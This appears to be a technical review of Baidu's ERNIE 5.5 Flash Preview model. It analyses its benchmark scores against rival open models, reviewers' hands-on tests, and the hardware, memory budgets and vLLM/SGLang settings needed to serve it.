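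The 3.5-point lead on OfficeQA Pro V2 could be due to chance. The test would need about 1,500 questions for a lead of that size at these scores to reach twice its standard error, or somewhat fewer if the models tend to miss the same questions, and few agent tests are that large.

The deficit on APEX-Agents is much harder to attribute to chance. The Preview trails Hy4 by 13.4 points, and the original version of the test had 480 tasks, which would give the gap a standard error of about three points. The deficit is also surprising because the test covers finance and law, two of the fields in Baidu's training data. One possible reason is that APEX-Agents requires a complete piece of professional work drawn from many files, which is a broader task than editing a spreadsheet or answering a question about an archive.

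The Preview comes second on all three general agent tests, behind Hy4 on BrowseComp and HLE and behind GLM-5.3-Flash on Toolathlon. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, enough for Hy4's 4.4-point lead to reflect a real difference if both models had the same search tools and limits. The 0.3-point gap on HLE is too small to show which model is better.

The Preview's 36.4 on SpreadsheetBench V2 is the highest score of the five models, but it suggests that the model still gets nearly two out of three tasks wrong. It also fails more than half of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anyone who uses it for spreadsheet or command-line work needs a way to check the results.

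### Asterisks, daggers and double scores

Many rival models have two scores on the same test, such as AA-LCR. Most likely, one is the developer's own score and the other, marked with an asterisk, is from Baidu's rerun.

The best support for this reading comes from Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results*, a proposed change to the page for GLM-5.3-Flash that lists scores from the model's own card. Its DeepSWE score is 63.4, the same as the figure without an asterisk in Baidu's table. The reading would also explain why, on five tests, every rival has only a score with an asterisk. Baidu would have had to run the models itself if it had no published figures to copy.

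雷峰网 says the asterisks in Baidu's launch chart mark vendors' self-assessments, and advises using the comparison only as a rough guide. "Vendor" could mean Baidu or the makers of the rival models. The ranks below are the same either way, because they depend only on which of the two scores a reader picks.

The two scores differ by a median of 2.0 points across the 17 pairs in the table. The score with an asterisk is lower in 11 pairs, including all seven for Hy4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the Preview's strongest rivals. It is higher in the other six, and the GLM models' scores were more often higher than lower. This pattern could arise without bias, because an agent's score depends on the software that gives it tools, the time and token limits and the sampling settings, and a developer tunes these for its own model.

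DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's two APEX-Agents scores differ far more than any other pair, at 69.8 without an asterisk and 43.9 with one. The 25.9-point gap looks more like the result of a technical problem, such as tool calls in a format that the test software could not read, than a measure of ability. The higher score is safer to use here.

The choice of score changes the Preview's rank on two of the 12 tests. On both NL2Repo-Bench and APEX-Agents it is third if the scores without asterisks count wherever they exist, and second if those with asterisks do. It stays first on four tests, second on five, and third on DeepSWE. The averages move more:

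| Average over the 12 tests | Scores without asterisks where available | Scores with asterisks where available |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4 | 57.5 |

The Preview's lead over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash grows from 1.4 points to 4.4, mostly because of the one odd APEX-Agents score. An average over such different tests is only a rough summary, but the five models' averages fall in the same order whichever source's figures are used.

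Of the Preview's four first places, those on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench are better supported. On these two, it also beats the scores that the rivals' developers presumably obtained under conditions they chose. On SpreadsheetBench V2 and OfficeQA Pro V2, every rival score appears to come from Baidu.

The daggers appear only in the HLE row and probably mark scores on the text-only part of the exam. About one in seven HLE questions comes with an image, and the Preview can't process images. GLM-5.3-Flash has no dagger, so its 39.9 may cover a different set of questions from the others. The document on Hugging Face lists a higher HLE score for the same model, 55.3, presumably with tools. It also lists 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 35.8 on version 4.0 in Baidu's table, so scores from different versions of a test aren't comparable.

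### Rivals outside the table

Baidu's launch chart covered eight tests. 雷峰网 reports that the Preview came first on AutomationBench and SpreadsheetBench V2, and second on DeepSWE, APEX-Agents, OfficeQA Pro V2 and DRACO, a test of research reports. It ranked lower on the other two, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Agents' Last Exam, though 雷峰网 still describes those results as near the top.

So at least two models in the launch chart scored higher than the Preview on Terminal-Bench, and at least one did on OfficeQA Pro V2. Since none of the four rivals in the table above did, the chart must have included other models, perhaps closed ones. The Preview's "first places" are among a handful of open models.

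Third of five on DeepSWE is better supported than the second place 雷峰网 reported, because the model card shows both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Hy4 ahead of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. Either the chart left one of them out or 雷峰网 miscounted.

### Scores relative to size

A small lead over a much larger model matters more to someone choosing which model to run than the same lead over a model of equal size, because the larger model needs more hardware.

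The clearest case is GLM-5.3, which the Preview beats on all 12 tests, whichever scores one uses. GLM-5, the first model in that series, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. If GLM-5.3 is about as large, it has more than two and a half times as many parameters as the Preview, and on Baidu's figures there would be little reason to buy the extra hardware for these tasks.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a closer match. Its predecessor has 284 billion parameters with 13 billion active, according to 智东西, and the newer version is probably similar. Using the scores without asterisks, the Preview scores higher on nine of the 12 tests, and DeepSeek scores higher on DeepSWE, NL2Repo-Bench and APEX-Agents. The two models need similar hardware, so the choice depends on the type of work, and DeepSeek's model looks stronger for large coding projects.

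Hy4's size is less certain. 智东西 reports that Tencent's earlier Hy3-preview has 295 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. If Hy4 is the same size, it needs about as much memory as ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview but half again as much computation per token on its active parameters. Hy4's average score is one point higher than ERNIE's, and it has a large advantage on APEX-Agents.

Baidu compared Base with an older set of models: the base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Hy3-preview, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which has 310 billion parameters with 15 billion active. 智东西 reports that Base led in several areas, especially reasoning, code and academic subjects, and calls it the best model of its size. These scores also come from Baidu.

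Baidu says Base had no mid-training, a stage at which developers often add reasoning and agent data. Base is therefore at a disadvantage in comparisons with any rival base model that was already trained on some of that data.

### The CodeArena score

The Preview's best-known outside result is a score of 1668 on CodeArena's WebDev leaderboard. *2800 亿参数、140 亿激活，文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 紫牛新闻, puts it second among open models and fourth among Chinese models, after larger models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

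CodeArena ranks models by votes. A visitor describes a website or web application, two anonymous models each build it, and the visitor picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like that of chess. The expected share of votes for model A against model B is

share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 30 means winning 54 percent. A model a few places down the list may therefore lose only slightly more often than it wins.

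The score came without a margin of error or a vote count. For a model facing opponents of about its own strength, the 95 percent margin is roughly ±680 / √n points, where n is the number of votes. That is ±39 points with 300 votes and ±12 with 3,000. The Preview had been public for only a day when the score first appeared, so the margin may have been wide enough to change the model's rank by several places.

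TMTPost's 12 November review, *实测百度文心5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), had given the same number and ranks in almost the same words, so both outlets probably took the sentence from Baidu. Scores on a live leaderboard shift as votes and new models come in, so an identical score 12 days later suggests that 紫牛新闻 repeated the launch figure instead of looking up the current one. The rank is from mid-November and could be different in December.

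Baidu's choice of categories also leaves out the overall rank. Three Chinese models are ahead, but closed American models may be too.

Even so, CodeArena is useful because Baidu did not choose the prompts or grade the answers. With only one open model ahead, the Preview must have ranked above DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hy4 and GLM-5.3 if they were on the board. This beats its third place on DeepSWE, but the two tests measure different things. CodeArena visitors judge what they can see and click, so an attractive layout earns votes, while badly organised code or a security hole may go unnoticed. The score is therefore better evidence for using the model to build web pages and prototypes than to maintain a large program.

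### Independent indexes

Artificial Analysis is the most obvious candidate for a broader check, but it doesn't appear to have published a score for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview as of early December 2026. It also couldn't test an earlier Baidu model. *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析* leaves the results blank and notes that the model had no public API, an obstacle that doesn't apply to 5.5 Flash Preview.

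Version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index combines nine tests, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its own edition of AutomationBench. Baidu's claim to lead is strongest on these two tests, so an independent run would check it directly. The index also includes FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code on whether a project's maintainer would accept it. A score on that test would help settle whether the Preview's code is as good as its web pages look.

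For now, how far the Preview is behind the best closed models can only be estimated. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models took to reach scores already reached by proprietary ones. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The Preview ranked below Kimi on CodeArena, so it probably trails by longer than Kimi in web development. CodeArena rankings are based on votes on web pages, so they are weak evidence about other tasks.

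Any independent score may also soon be outdated, because a finished version could score differently on all of these tests. TMTPost reports that Sun Tianxiang, head of Baidu's foundation model department, said at Baidu World that the team was working to drop "Preview" from the name as soon as possible.

### What the reviewers tried

TMTPost tested web pages, games, video and office work. 雷峰网 tried one long game request. The times below are the reviewers' own.

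| Reviewer | Task | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMTPost | Web page with a friendship personality test | 2 min 17 s | Complete quiz with a consistent visual style |
| TMTPost | 3D version of gomoku (five in a row) | Under 2 min | Playable and attractive |
| TMTPost | Business game in the style of Monopoly | Nearly 20 min | Playable, with a good mix of luck and strategy |
| TMTPost | 15-second video on the history of Western art | 40 min | Covers cave paintings to modern art |
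| TMTPost | Report on the memory-chip industry | Under 5 min | 32 pages |
| 雷峰网 | Rhythm game with reacting characters and changing scenery | 7 min 32 s | Working version after several rounds |

The personality test is the most informative of TMTPost's tasks because the request was specific. The reviewer used fewer than 200 characters to ask for six questions, three scoring scales, a result card and a button to copy the text. The page also had to work on different screen sizes and handle having no answers yet. The model delivered all the main parts and added an introduction and transitions between questions. The design, which used muted colours and looked like an old archive folder, impressed the reviewer most. That praise is consistent with the model's CodeArena result, where appearance also counts.

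The gomoku game is a weaker test because, as TMTPost itself points out, different models produce much the same result from a one-sentence request for a small game. The business game is a better test, but the reviewer left most of the design to the model, so it had little to get wrong.

For the videos, the model wrote code that drew every frame, without an outside image library. The reviewer also asked for a history of Chinese art, a dancing dinosaur and an animated trailer for the *Odyssey*. Characters and scenes stayed consistent, and cuts between shots mostly worked. The model was weaker at fine detail in complicated movements and at keeping long shots stable. These weaknesses are to be expected, because it can't see its own output and has to work out from the code where, for example, an arm will be.

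TMTPost's heading lists a score of 93.8 for the memory-chip report. Neither the score nor the length shows whether the report's figures are correct, which matters most in an investment report. A person would need longer to check 20 of those figures against their sources than the model needed to write all 32 pages.

雷峰网 made a harder request. It asked for a musical comedy game in which the surrounding characters react to each success or failure, unexpected events interrupt play, and everyone joins in the finale. If the program tracked a character's state incorrectly, that character could get stuck, for instance in a nervous pose after a few missed beats, and disrupt the rest of the scene. After several rounds, the final version ran, introduced its characters in order, judged the player's timing and played the closing sequence. 雷峰网 cautions that a single case can't show how reliably the model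 produces such results.

Neither TMTPost nor the other reviewer measured how often the model succeeds on repeated attempts, so their reviews show what it can do on a good run. TMTPost also says the model was faster than other leading Chinese models, but doesn't give the other models' times.

Neither article has a sponsorship label next to its headline or byline, but both rely heavily on Baidu's material. They appeared on 12 November, the opening day of Baidu World, mix their own tests with Baidu's demonstrations, and are positive in tone throughout. Outlets can depend on a company for early access or interviews without being paid for an article, so the missing label is only weak evidence of independence.

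### Baidu's game and 3D demonstrations

The most ambitious examples in both reviews are Baidu's own. In the largest, the model spent 11 hours building a martial arts game in Unreal Engine 5.8. It combined material made for several generations of the engine into one project and wrote the game in C++. In test play, characters floated above the ground and ran in the wrong direction, and cameras were misplaced. The model turned each problem into a test that code could run. A test for floating, for example, might measure the gap between a character's feet and the ground and fail if it exceeds a few centimetres.

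This is a sensible way for a text-only model to work on something visual, and it resembles how programmers prevent old faults from returning. But somebody or something first has to notice that a character is floating, and 雷峰网's account doesn't make clear who or what did. If people played the game and described the faults, the 11 hours include human help that a developer would also have to supply.

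Baidu also had the model build nearly 100 small mobile games in eight genres. Most of the 24 featured games separate the rules from the graphics, so a program can play thousands of rounds without drawing anything. Automated players and searches through possible moves then check that levels are solvable and the difficulty is reasonable, but they can't check whether a game is fun.

The demonstrations of 3D work used Blender. In one, two agents running the model divided an airport scene between them. The first looked up the layout in map data, downloaded licensed plant and vehicle assets, and built the terminal and airfield. The second built the aircraft by joining cross-sections into a smooth body. They then matched the scale and position of the two parts and rendered an animation. In another demonstration, the model researched the Japanese temple Hōryū-ji and built it roof by roof, with scanned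 Buddha statues and plants from public sources.

Neither reviewer repeated Baidu's 3D modelling examples. TMTPost's three-dimensional gomoku board ran in a browser and has little in common with a building in Blender or a machine part in a CAD program. For 3D modelling, the only evidence is examples that Baidu selected, and Baidu gave no count of failed attempts.

Developers can test simple parts cheaply, because a CAD program can measure what the model has made. Suppose the request is for a plate of 80 × 40 × 5 mm with two holes, each 6 mm wide and going all the way through. Its volume should be

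80 × 40 × 5 − 2 × π × 3² × 5 = 15,717 mm³

A script can compare this with the actual volume and then check the hole positions. Requesting twenty such parts five times each would give a success rate, which none of the demonstrations provide.

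## Hardware and software for running the model

ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview uses 14 billion parameters per token, but an inference engine has to load all of the model's parameters, so memory largely determines which hardware can run it. By the estimates below, the 8-bit version fits on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and leaves room for 9 to 56 sessions of a million tokens each, depending on how the engine divides the work. The 4-bit version should fit on a single GPU with 288 GB of memory. Two weeks after the release, nobody appears to have published speeds for the model on their own hardware, so the speeds here are either calculated or taken from measurements of similar models.

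### Files and download sizes

Baidu distributes the weights as safetensors files, which contain only numbers and their labels, so loading them can't run hidden code, a risk with older formats. Local Model Watch names the BF16 repository, `baidu/ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview-BF16`, and mentions FP4 and FP8 versions. The suffix matters when downloading because Baidu published Base in two repositories, one ending in "-BF16" and one without a suffix, which most likely holds the FP8 version. vLLM lists five memory figures for the family, which would fit three formats for the Preview and two for Base.

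Those memory figures also allow an estimate of the file sizes. vLLM uses a formula for the memory figures in its recipes, and it appears to add 20 percent to the weights. For 286 billion parameters in BF16, that gives 286 × 2 × 1.2 = 686 GB, and the listed figure is 688. The same rule matches the 67 GB listed for a 28-billion-parameter ERNIE 4.5 model, though not the 106 GB listed for a smaller one. Dividing by 1.2 gives these sizes:

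| Format | Estimated size | In GiB | Download at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 573 GB | 534 | 76 minutes |
| FP8 | 289 GB | 269 | 39 minutes |
| MXFP4 | 167 GB | 155 | 22 minutes |

These sizes are estimates, so anyone buying hardware should first check the exact size in each repository's file list. The table includes a GiB column because many tools report memory in GiB, and a GiB is 7 percent larger than a GB.

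The FP8 estimate is consistent with the size of a similar model. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a deployment guide for a model with 321 billion parameters, gives about 306 GiB for the FP8 weights, or 1.02 bytes per parameter. At that rate, ERNIE's FP8 weights would take 293 GB.

The 4-bit estimate is well above 143 GB, the model's size at half a byte per parameter. In MXFP4, every block of 32 parameters shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each parameter takes an average of 4.25 bits. The 271 billion parameters in the experts would need 144 GB. The other 15 billion would add 15 GB in FP8 or 30 GB in BF16, for a total of 159 to 174 GB.

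A 4-bit copy of a model can be almost as large as an 8-bit copy. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* lists an MXFP4 (4-bit) copy of that Alibaba model at 169.8 GiB and the FP8 (8-bit) copy at 172.8 GiB. The sizes are presumably this close because the 4-bit copy keeps large parts of the model at higher precision.

FP8 is the sensible default for serving the model on a large server. BF16 needs twice the memory and is mainly useful for fine-tuning or producing other formats. The 4-bit version needs the least hardware but is the most likely to lose accuracy, so it is worth comparing with FP8 on real tasks before using it.

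### How to divide the model among GPUs

The number of sessions a server can hold depends on how the engine splits the model.

**Tensor parallelism** cuts the matrices in each layer into slices and gives one to each GPU. All the GPUs work on the same token, which makes it fast for a single user. The drawback is that each GPU usually needs a full copy of the cache, so a server with eight GPUs stores it eight times. In ordinary attention, each GPU can store just the keys and values for its own heads, but all 64 heads in an MLA layer read the same latent.

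With **data-parallel attention**, each GPU handles its own sessions. It stores the cache for only those sessions but needs a full copy of the attention weights. Deployments normally combine this with **expert parallelism**, in which each GPU holds complete experts. With eight GPUs, each holds 64 of the 512 experts in each layer.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each GPU or machine a range of layers. A token passes through them in turn, so adding more doesn't make the model faster for a single user. They exchange little data, so the method suits machines with a slower connection between them.

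An engine can combine these methods. LMSYS's *SGLang Day-0 Support for MiMo-V2-Flash Model* (2025), from the organisation behind SGLang, describes a test with two data-parallel groups of four GPUs each. Tensor parallelism split the attention computation within each group, and the experts were spread over all eight GPUs.

### A memory budget for three servers

For each GPU, the room for the cache is

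cache room = 0.9 × GPU memory − weights on that GPU − working space

The factor of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the memory unused as a safety margin. Working space holds intermediate results, and the 8 GB per GPU used here is an assumption. A full million-token session takes about 9.2 GB of cache in BF16 by the earlier estimate, and a 32K session takes 0.29 GB. With tensor parallelism, this gives:

| GB per GPU | 8 × H200, FP8 | 8 × H200, BF16 | 4 × GB300, FP8 | 1 × MI355X, FP4 |
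|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 141 | 141 | 288 | 288 |
| 90 percent of memory | 126.9 | 126.9 | 259.2 | 259.2 |
| Weights | 36.1 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 167.0 |
| Working space (assumed) | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Room for cache | 82.8 | 47.3 | 179.0 | 84.2 |
| **Million-token sessions on the server** | 9 | 5 | 19 | 9 |
| **32K sessions on the server** | 284 | 162 | 614 | 288 |

The GB300 is an NVIDIA GPU and the MI355X is from AMD. The last column shows only that the model should fit. It doesn't show whether vLLM can run ERNIE on AMD chips, and neither does the MXFP4 entry in vLLM's list.

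Data-parallel attention holds several times as many sessions, even though each GPU has less room:

| | 8 × H200, FP8 | 8 × H200, BF16 | 4 × GB300, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per GPU | 51.9 GB | 98.8 GB | 85.8 GB |
| Room for cache per GPU | 67.0 GB | 20.2 GB | 165.5 GB |
| **Million-token sessions on the server** | 56 | 16 | 72 |
| **32K sessions on the server** | 1,840 | 552 | 2,268 |

A mixed arrangement like the one LMSYS tested would hold 16 sessions of a million tokens each on eight H200s in FP8. Four H200s, also in FP8, have room for five such sessions with tensor parallelism, or 12 with data-parallel attention.

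Memory sets these limits, but speed will usually set a lower one. A server with room for 1,840 sessions of 32K tokens couldn't answer them all at once at a comfortable speed. The memory is still useful, because the engine can keep the caches of idle conversations and resume them without reprocessing their text.

Storing the cache in the formats DeepSeek-V4 uses would reduce a full session to 4.6 GB and nearly double the number of sessions that fit. Every additional 9 GB of working space per GPU reduces the number of million-token sessions by one with tensor parallelism, or by one per GPU with data-parallel attention. In vLLM's test of Qwen3.8 Flash Next in BF16, each of two GPUs held about 168 GiB of weights and used about 190 GiB in total, so the cache and working space together took about 22 GiB.

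Long prompts can need far more than 8 GB of working space if the engine stores all of the indexer's scores at once. During prefill, the indexer in an MLA layer scores every earlier token for each new one. For 8,192 new tokens at the end of a full window, that is 8.6 billion scores, which take up 34 GB as 32-bit numbers. An engine can avoid this by scoring a few hundred tokens at a time. Running a million-token prompt is therefore a better test of a memory budget than checking that the engine starts.

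### Starting the model with vLLM

vLLM lists version 0.32.0 as the minimum for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. Baidu also has a vLLM-ERNIE plugin. A plugin adds a model to vLLM without changing vLLM itself, but it depends on vLLM's internal interfaces, so it is safest to install the exact version its instructions name. A newer version may break it.

The command below starts the BF16 version on eight H200s with a context window of 131,072 tokens. It uses general vLLM options, and any different settings in the Quick Start instructions that Baidu publishes with its models should take precedence.

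```
vllm serve baidu/ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Preview-BF16 \
  --tensor-parallel-size 8 \
  --enable-expert-parallel \
  --max-model-len 131072 \
  --max-num-seqs 16 \
  --max-num-batched-tokens 8192 \
  --gpu-memory-utilization 0.90 \
  --enable-prefix-caching
```

Sixteen full requests of that length need about 18 GB of cache, well below the 47 GB available on each GPU. vLLM's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B Deployment Tutorial* explains most of these options:

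- `--max-model-len` is the limit on input and output together for one request. At 131,072, a prompt of 130,000 tokens leaves only 1,072 for reasoning and the answer. The full window is 1,048,576.
- `--max-num-seqs` limits how many requests each data-parallel group works on at once. Others wait in a queue. In a load test, this number times the number of groups should be at least as high as the number of simultaneous requests, or the test will partly measure the queue.
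- `--max-num-batched-tokens` limits how many tokens the engine processes in one step. A higher value makes prefill more efficient but needs more working space.
- `--gpu-memory-utilization` is the share of GPU memory that vLLM may use. A higher value leaves more room for the cache, but the engine can run out of memory if a real workload needs more than the trial run at startup did.
- `--enable-prefix-caching` lets requests that begin with the same text share its cache.

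The step size also affects how smoothly other users get their answers. Suppose a server can do 4 quadrillion operations per second and one user sends a million-token prompt. With steps of 8,192 tokens, each step takes about 0.2 seconds on average, so each of the other users gets about five new tokens per second until the prompt is finished, not counting drafting. With steps of 2,048 tokens, they each get about 19. The long prompt takes somewhat longer, though, because smaller steps use the chips less efficiently.

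Prefix caching works only if the shared text comes at the start of the prompt and is identical token for token. Even a changing date at the top prevents reuse.

ERNIE's mixed cache may complicate prefix reuse. vLLM's tutorial warns that Qwen 3.5, which also combines different kinds of layers, may not reuse short prefixes because the engine sometimes has to manage the cache in large blocks. ERNIE's HCA layers produce one entry per 128 tokens, so its smallest reusable block is probably at least that long. The loss would be trivial for a long contract but noticeable for a service that puts the same short instruction before every request.

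### Starting the model with SGLang

紫牛新闻 names SGLang as a supported engine but gives no minimum version. The safest choice is the version or container image in Baidu's instructions, or else a version released after the weights. The main options correspond closely to those of vLLM:

| Purpose | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs for tensor parallelism | `--tensor-parallel-size` | `--tp-size` |
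| Longest request | `--max-model-len` | `--context-length` |
| Requests at once | `--max-num-seqs` | `--max-running-requests` |
| Tokens per prefill step | `--max-num-batched-tokens` | `--chunked-prefill-size` |
| Share of GPU memory | `--gpu-memory-utilization` | `--mem-fraction-static` |
| Reuse of shared openings | `--enable-prefix-caching` | On by default |

In vLLM, the memory setting is the share of GPU memory for weights, cache and working space, but in SGLang it covers only weights and cache, and working space has to fit into the rest. A value of 0.90 in SGLang leaves about 14 GB of an H200 for working space, which may be too little for long prompts. Copying the value from vLLM to SGLang can therefore cause a crash.

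SGLang enables data-parallel attention with `--enable-dp-attention` and `--dp-size`. This is the first setting to try on a server for many users with long documents, since it raises the number of million-token sessions on eight H200s from 9 to 56. A server for one or two users should be faster with tensor parallelism, because with data-parallel attention a single GPU has to read all the attention weights for a user's next token while the others are mostly idle.

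### Switching on drafting

The engines may not use a model's drafter by default. In vLLM, `--speculative-config` sets the drafting method and the number of tokens to draft. The method name for ECHO has to come from Baidu's instructions, because a setting made for another model's drafter may load the wrong parameters or fail.

SGLang has three main settings for token-by-token drafters:

- `--speculative-num-steps` is how many times the drafter runs in a row.
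- `--speculative-eagle-topk` is how many alternatives it keeps at each step.
- `--speculative-num-draft-tokens` is how many tokens the full model checks in one pass.

With three steps and one alternative, the drafter proposes a single chain of three tokens. The full model then checks four, because the count includes the last token that model generated. SGLang's *Speculative Decoding* advises either setting all three options or leaving them all out so that the engine chooses them. SGLang also provides a script that tries out combinations, and an adaptive mode for workloads in which acceptance rates vary between requests. SGLang's advice is for the EAGLE family of drafters, and whether ERNIE's drafter uses the same settings is unconfirmed.

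One alternative per step is a reasonable starting point for ERNIE. More alternatives raise the chance that one is right, but each check then takes more computation. Drafting helps less on a busy server, so developers should compare draft lengths both with a single user and at the expected load.

The weight files may contain a second copy of the last layer for drafting. Hugging Face lists 286 billion parameters, about 6 billion more than Baidu's own total, and the experts in one layer have 6.4 billion, although Baidu may just have rounded its total down. A second copy would suit engines whose drafting code loads a separate module. The index file that comes with the weights lists every layer, so a 44th layer there would confirm the copy.

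### Tool calls and reasoning

A model calls a tool by writing text in a fixed format, such as the name of a function followed by its arguments. A parser in the engine turns this text into fields that a program can use. Another parser separates the model's reasoning from its answer. Both vLLM and SGLang have options for these parsers, `--tool-call-parser` and `--reasoning-parser`. vLLM also needs `--enable-auto-tool-choice` for the model to choose when to call a tool.

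The parsers have to match the format that the Preview learned in post-training, so a parser for ERNIE 4.5 may not work. With the wrong parser, a tool call may appear as raw text in the answer, or the program may receive no answer because the engine has labeled all the output as reasoning. Either fault can make the model seem worse at agent tasks than it is.

A short test catches most of these problems. The developer defines one function, such as a currency converter, and asks the model for the value of 250 euros in yen. The response should contain a call with the right function name and valid arguments. The developer then returns an invented rate and checks that the model uses it. The test is worth repeating with two calls in one response, with streaming on, and with drafting on, because each changes how the text reaches the parser.

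### How fast it might be

The table gives rough estimates of prefill time based on ERNIE's design. Each token needs about 28 billion operations for the active parameters, plus operations for attention, which increase as the text gets longer. The estimates rest on the earlier assumptions about the attention layers, including an indexer with 64 heads, and on the assumption that a server with eight H200s sustains 4 quadrillion operations per second, about a quarter of its theoretical maximum in FP8.

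| Prompt | Operations in total | Estimated prefill time |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 1.1 quadrillion | 0.3 seconds |
| 131,072 tokens | 5.1 quadrillion | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 107 quadrillion | 27 seconds |

The longest prompt has 32 times as many tokens as the shortest but needs 100 times as much arithmetic. With only four indexer heads, the million-token prompt would take about 14 seconds. Real times will probably be longer, especially in the first months, because new attention code rarely uses a chip efficiently.

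Decoding should slow down much less. With tensor parallelism on eight GPUs, each GPU reads about 1.75 GB of parameters per token in FP8. At a full window, it also reads about 1.9 GB of cache, because every GPU has its own copy. If memory reads took all the time, each pass would take about twice as long as on a short text. The GPUs also spend time exchanging results, which takes equally long at any text length, so the relative slowdown should be smaller.

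Measurements of a similar model, MiMo-V2-Flash, support the expectation that decode speed holds up at moderate context lengths. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.5, which is slightly larger than ERNIE, on MiMo-V2-Flash, according to vLLM's *MiMo V2.5*. With up to 64K input tokens and 16 requests in each of the two groups, LMSYS measured about 150 tokens per second for each request, or about 4,800 for the server. The drafter contributed much of this speed. Each pass yielded 3.6 tokens on average, so the model ran only about 42 passes per second.

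If ERNIE ran as many passes per second as MiMo and gained 2.95 tokens from each, as it would with three drafted tokens per pass and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, it would produce about 120 tokens per second for each request. This is only an illustration, because MiMo uses full attention in one layer out of six and limits the rest to the last 128 tokens, and LMSYS had prepared SGLang for it before its release. The test also used contexts only up to a sixteenth of ERNIE's window.

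Tuning can matter more than the choice of server. *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node* (Yoneda, 2026) describes how the software company Fixstars tuned servers running GLM-5.1, a model more than two and a half times the size of ERNIE. On eight H200s, tuning cut the time within which 90 percent of requests received their first token from 59 seconds to 3.8. A server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs met all of Fixstars' speed targets with 90 users. GLM-5.1 is too different from ERNIE for these times to apply, but the fifteenfold improvement on the same chips shows that a server's speed on a first attempt may be far below what it can reach.

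A useful speed benchmark of ERNIE would report time to first token and decode speed separately, for prompts of about 8,000, 128,000 and 1,000,000 tokens and for one, eight and 32 simultaneous users. It should also state the number format, the engine version, how the model is split across GPUs, and the draft length. Each prompt should begin differently, or prefix caching will make every run after the first look far too fast.

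### Faults to look for

Speed measurements and detailed bug reports for the Preview are both scarce. The problems in the table are inferred from how the engines work and are likely with any new model of this kind.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The engine doesn't recognise the model | vLLM or the plugin is too old | vLLM 0.32.0 or the version Baidu names |
| It refuses to start for lack of cache | The longest request doesn't fit | A lower `--max-model-len` or an FP8 cache |
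| It starts but crashes on long prompts | Too little working space | Fewer tokens per step, or a lower memory share |
| Follow-up questions are as slow as the first | The engine isn't reusing the prefix | Identical text at the start of each request |
| Tool calls appear in the answer | The wrong parser | The parser Baidu names |
| Generation slows down under load | Drafting uses scarce computing capacity | Fewer drafted tokens, or none |

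ERNIE may need specific software versions, as GLM-5.3-Flash does. Running GLM in vLLM requires an image with built-in support for GLM's architecture and the matching version of another vLLM component, along with FlashInfer 0.6.17 or newer. Older versions of FlashInfer, a library of attention code for GPUs, lack the form of sparse MLA that GLM uses. ERNIE also has sparse MLA layers, as well as HCA layers that GLM doesn't have, so using a complete container image is safer than updating one package at a time.

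Some faults produce no error message. If the engine handles the compressed cache incorrectly, short answers may look perfect while the model loses details from long texts. Developers should therefore start with a short window and drafting switched off, save the answers to a few dozen prompts for comparison, and then change one setting at a time. With random sampling switched off, drafting should leave nearly all the answers unchanged. Small rounding differences can change an occasional word, but a clear drop in quality suggests a bug.

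### Smaller machines and community conversions

Two DGX Sparks are the cheapest setup reported to run similar models. The Spark is a small NVIDIA computer whose processor and GPU share 128 GB of memory. A user's log, *NVIDIA DGX Spark (Blackwell GB10) 双机 196B Step 3.5 Flash 大模型部署完整实录*, describes running a model with 196 billion parameters on two of them. vLLM could use about 120 GiB on one machine and 122 GiB on the other, because the operating system needs some of the memory. Pipeline parallelism put the first 23 layers on one machine and the last 22 on the other, and a direct high-speed network link connected the two.

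*MiMo-V2.5* is a closer match. In *MiMo-V2.5-NVFP4 on 2x Spark Cluster*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum describes running a 4-bit copy on two Sparks. The setup used tensor parallelism, a development version of vLLM, a window of 131,072 tokens, an FP8 cache and two drafted tokens per check. The user published patches so that others could reproduce it. Text and image input worked, but the user hadn't tested audio or video.

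ERNIE's 4-bit version should fit too. Each Spark would hold about 84 GB of weights. With another 8 GB set aside for working space, the machine with less usable memory would have about 24 GB left. That is enough for two sessions of a million tokens each with tensor parallelism. Pipeline parallelism would allow five if each machine gets three of the six MLA layers, because each would then store the cache only for its own layers.

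Speed is the bigger problem. The Spark's memory bandwidth is 273 GB per second according to the log, compared with about 3,350 for an H100. Generating one token requires reading ERNIE's selected experts, which take about 2.8 GB in MXFP4, and the other 8.7 billion active parameters, which take 8.7 GB in FP8 or 17.4 GB in BF16. This takes 42 to 74 milliseconds, so two Sparks in a pipeline couldn't exceed about 14 to 24 tokens per second without drafting. Tensor parallelism could at best double that limit.

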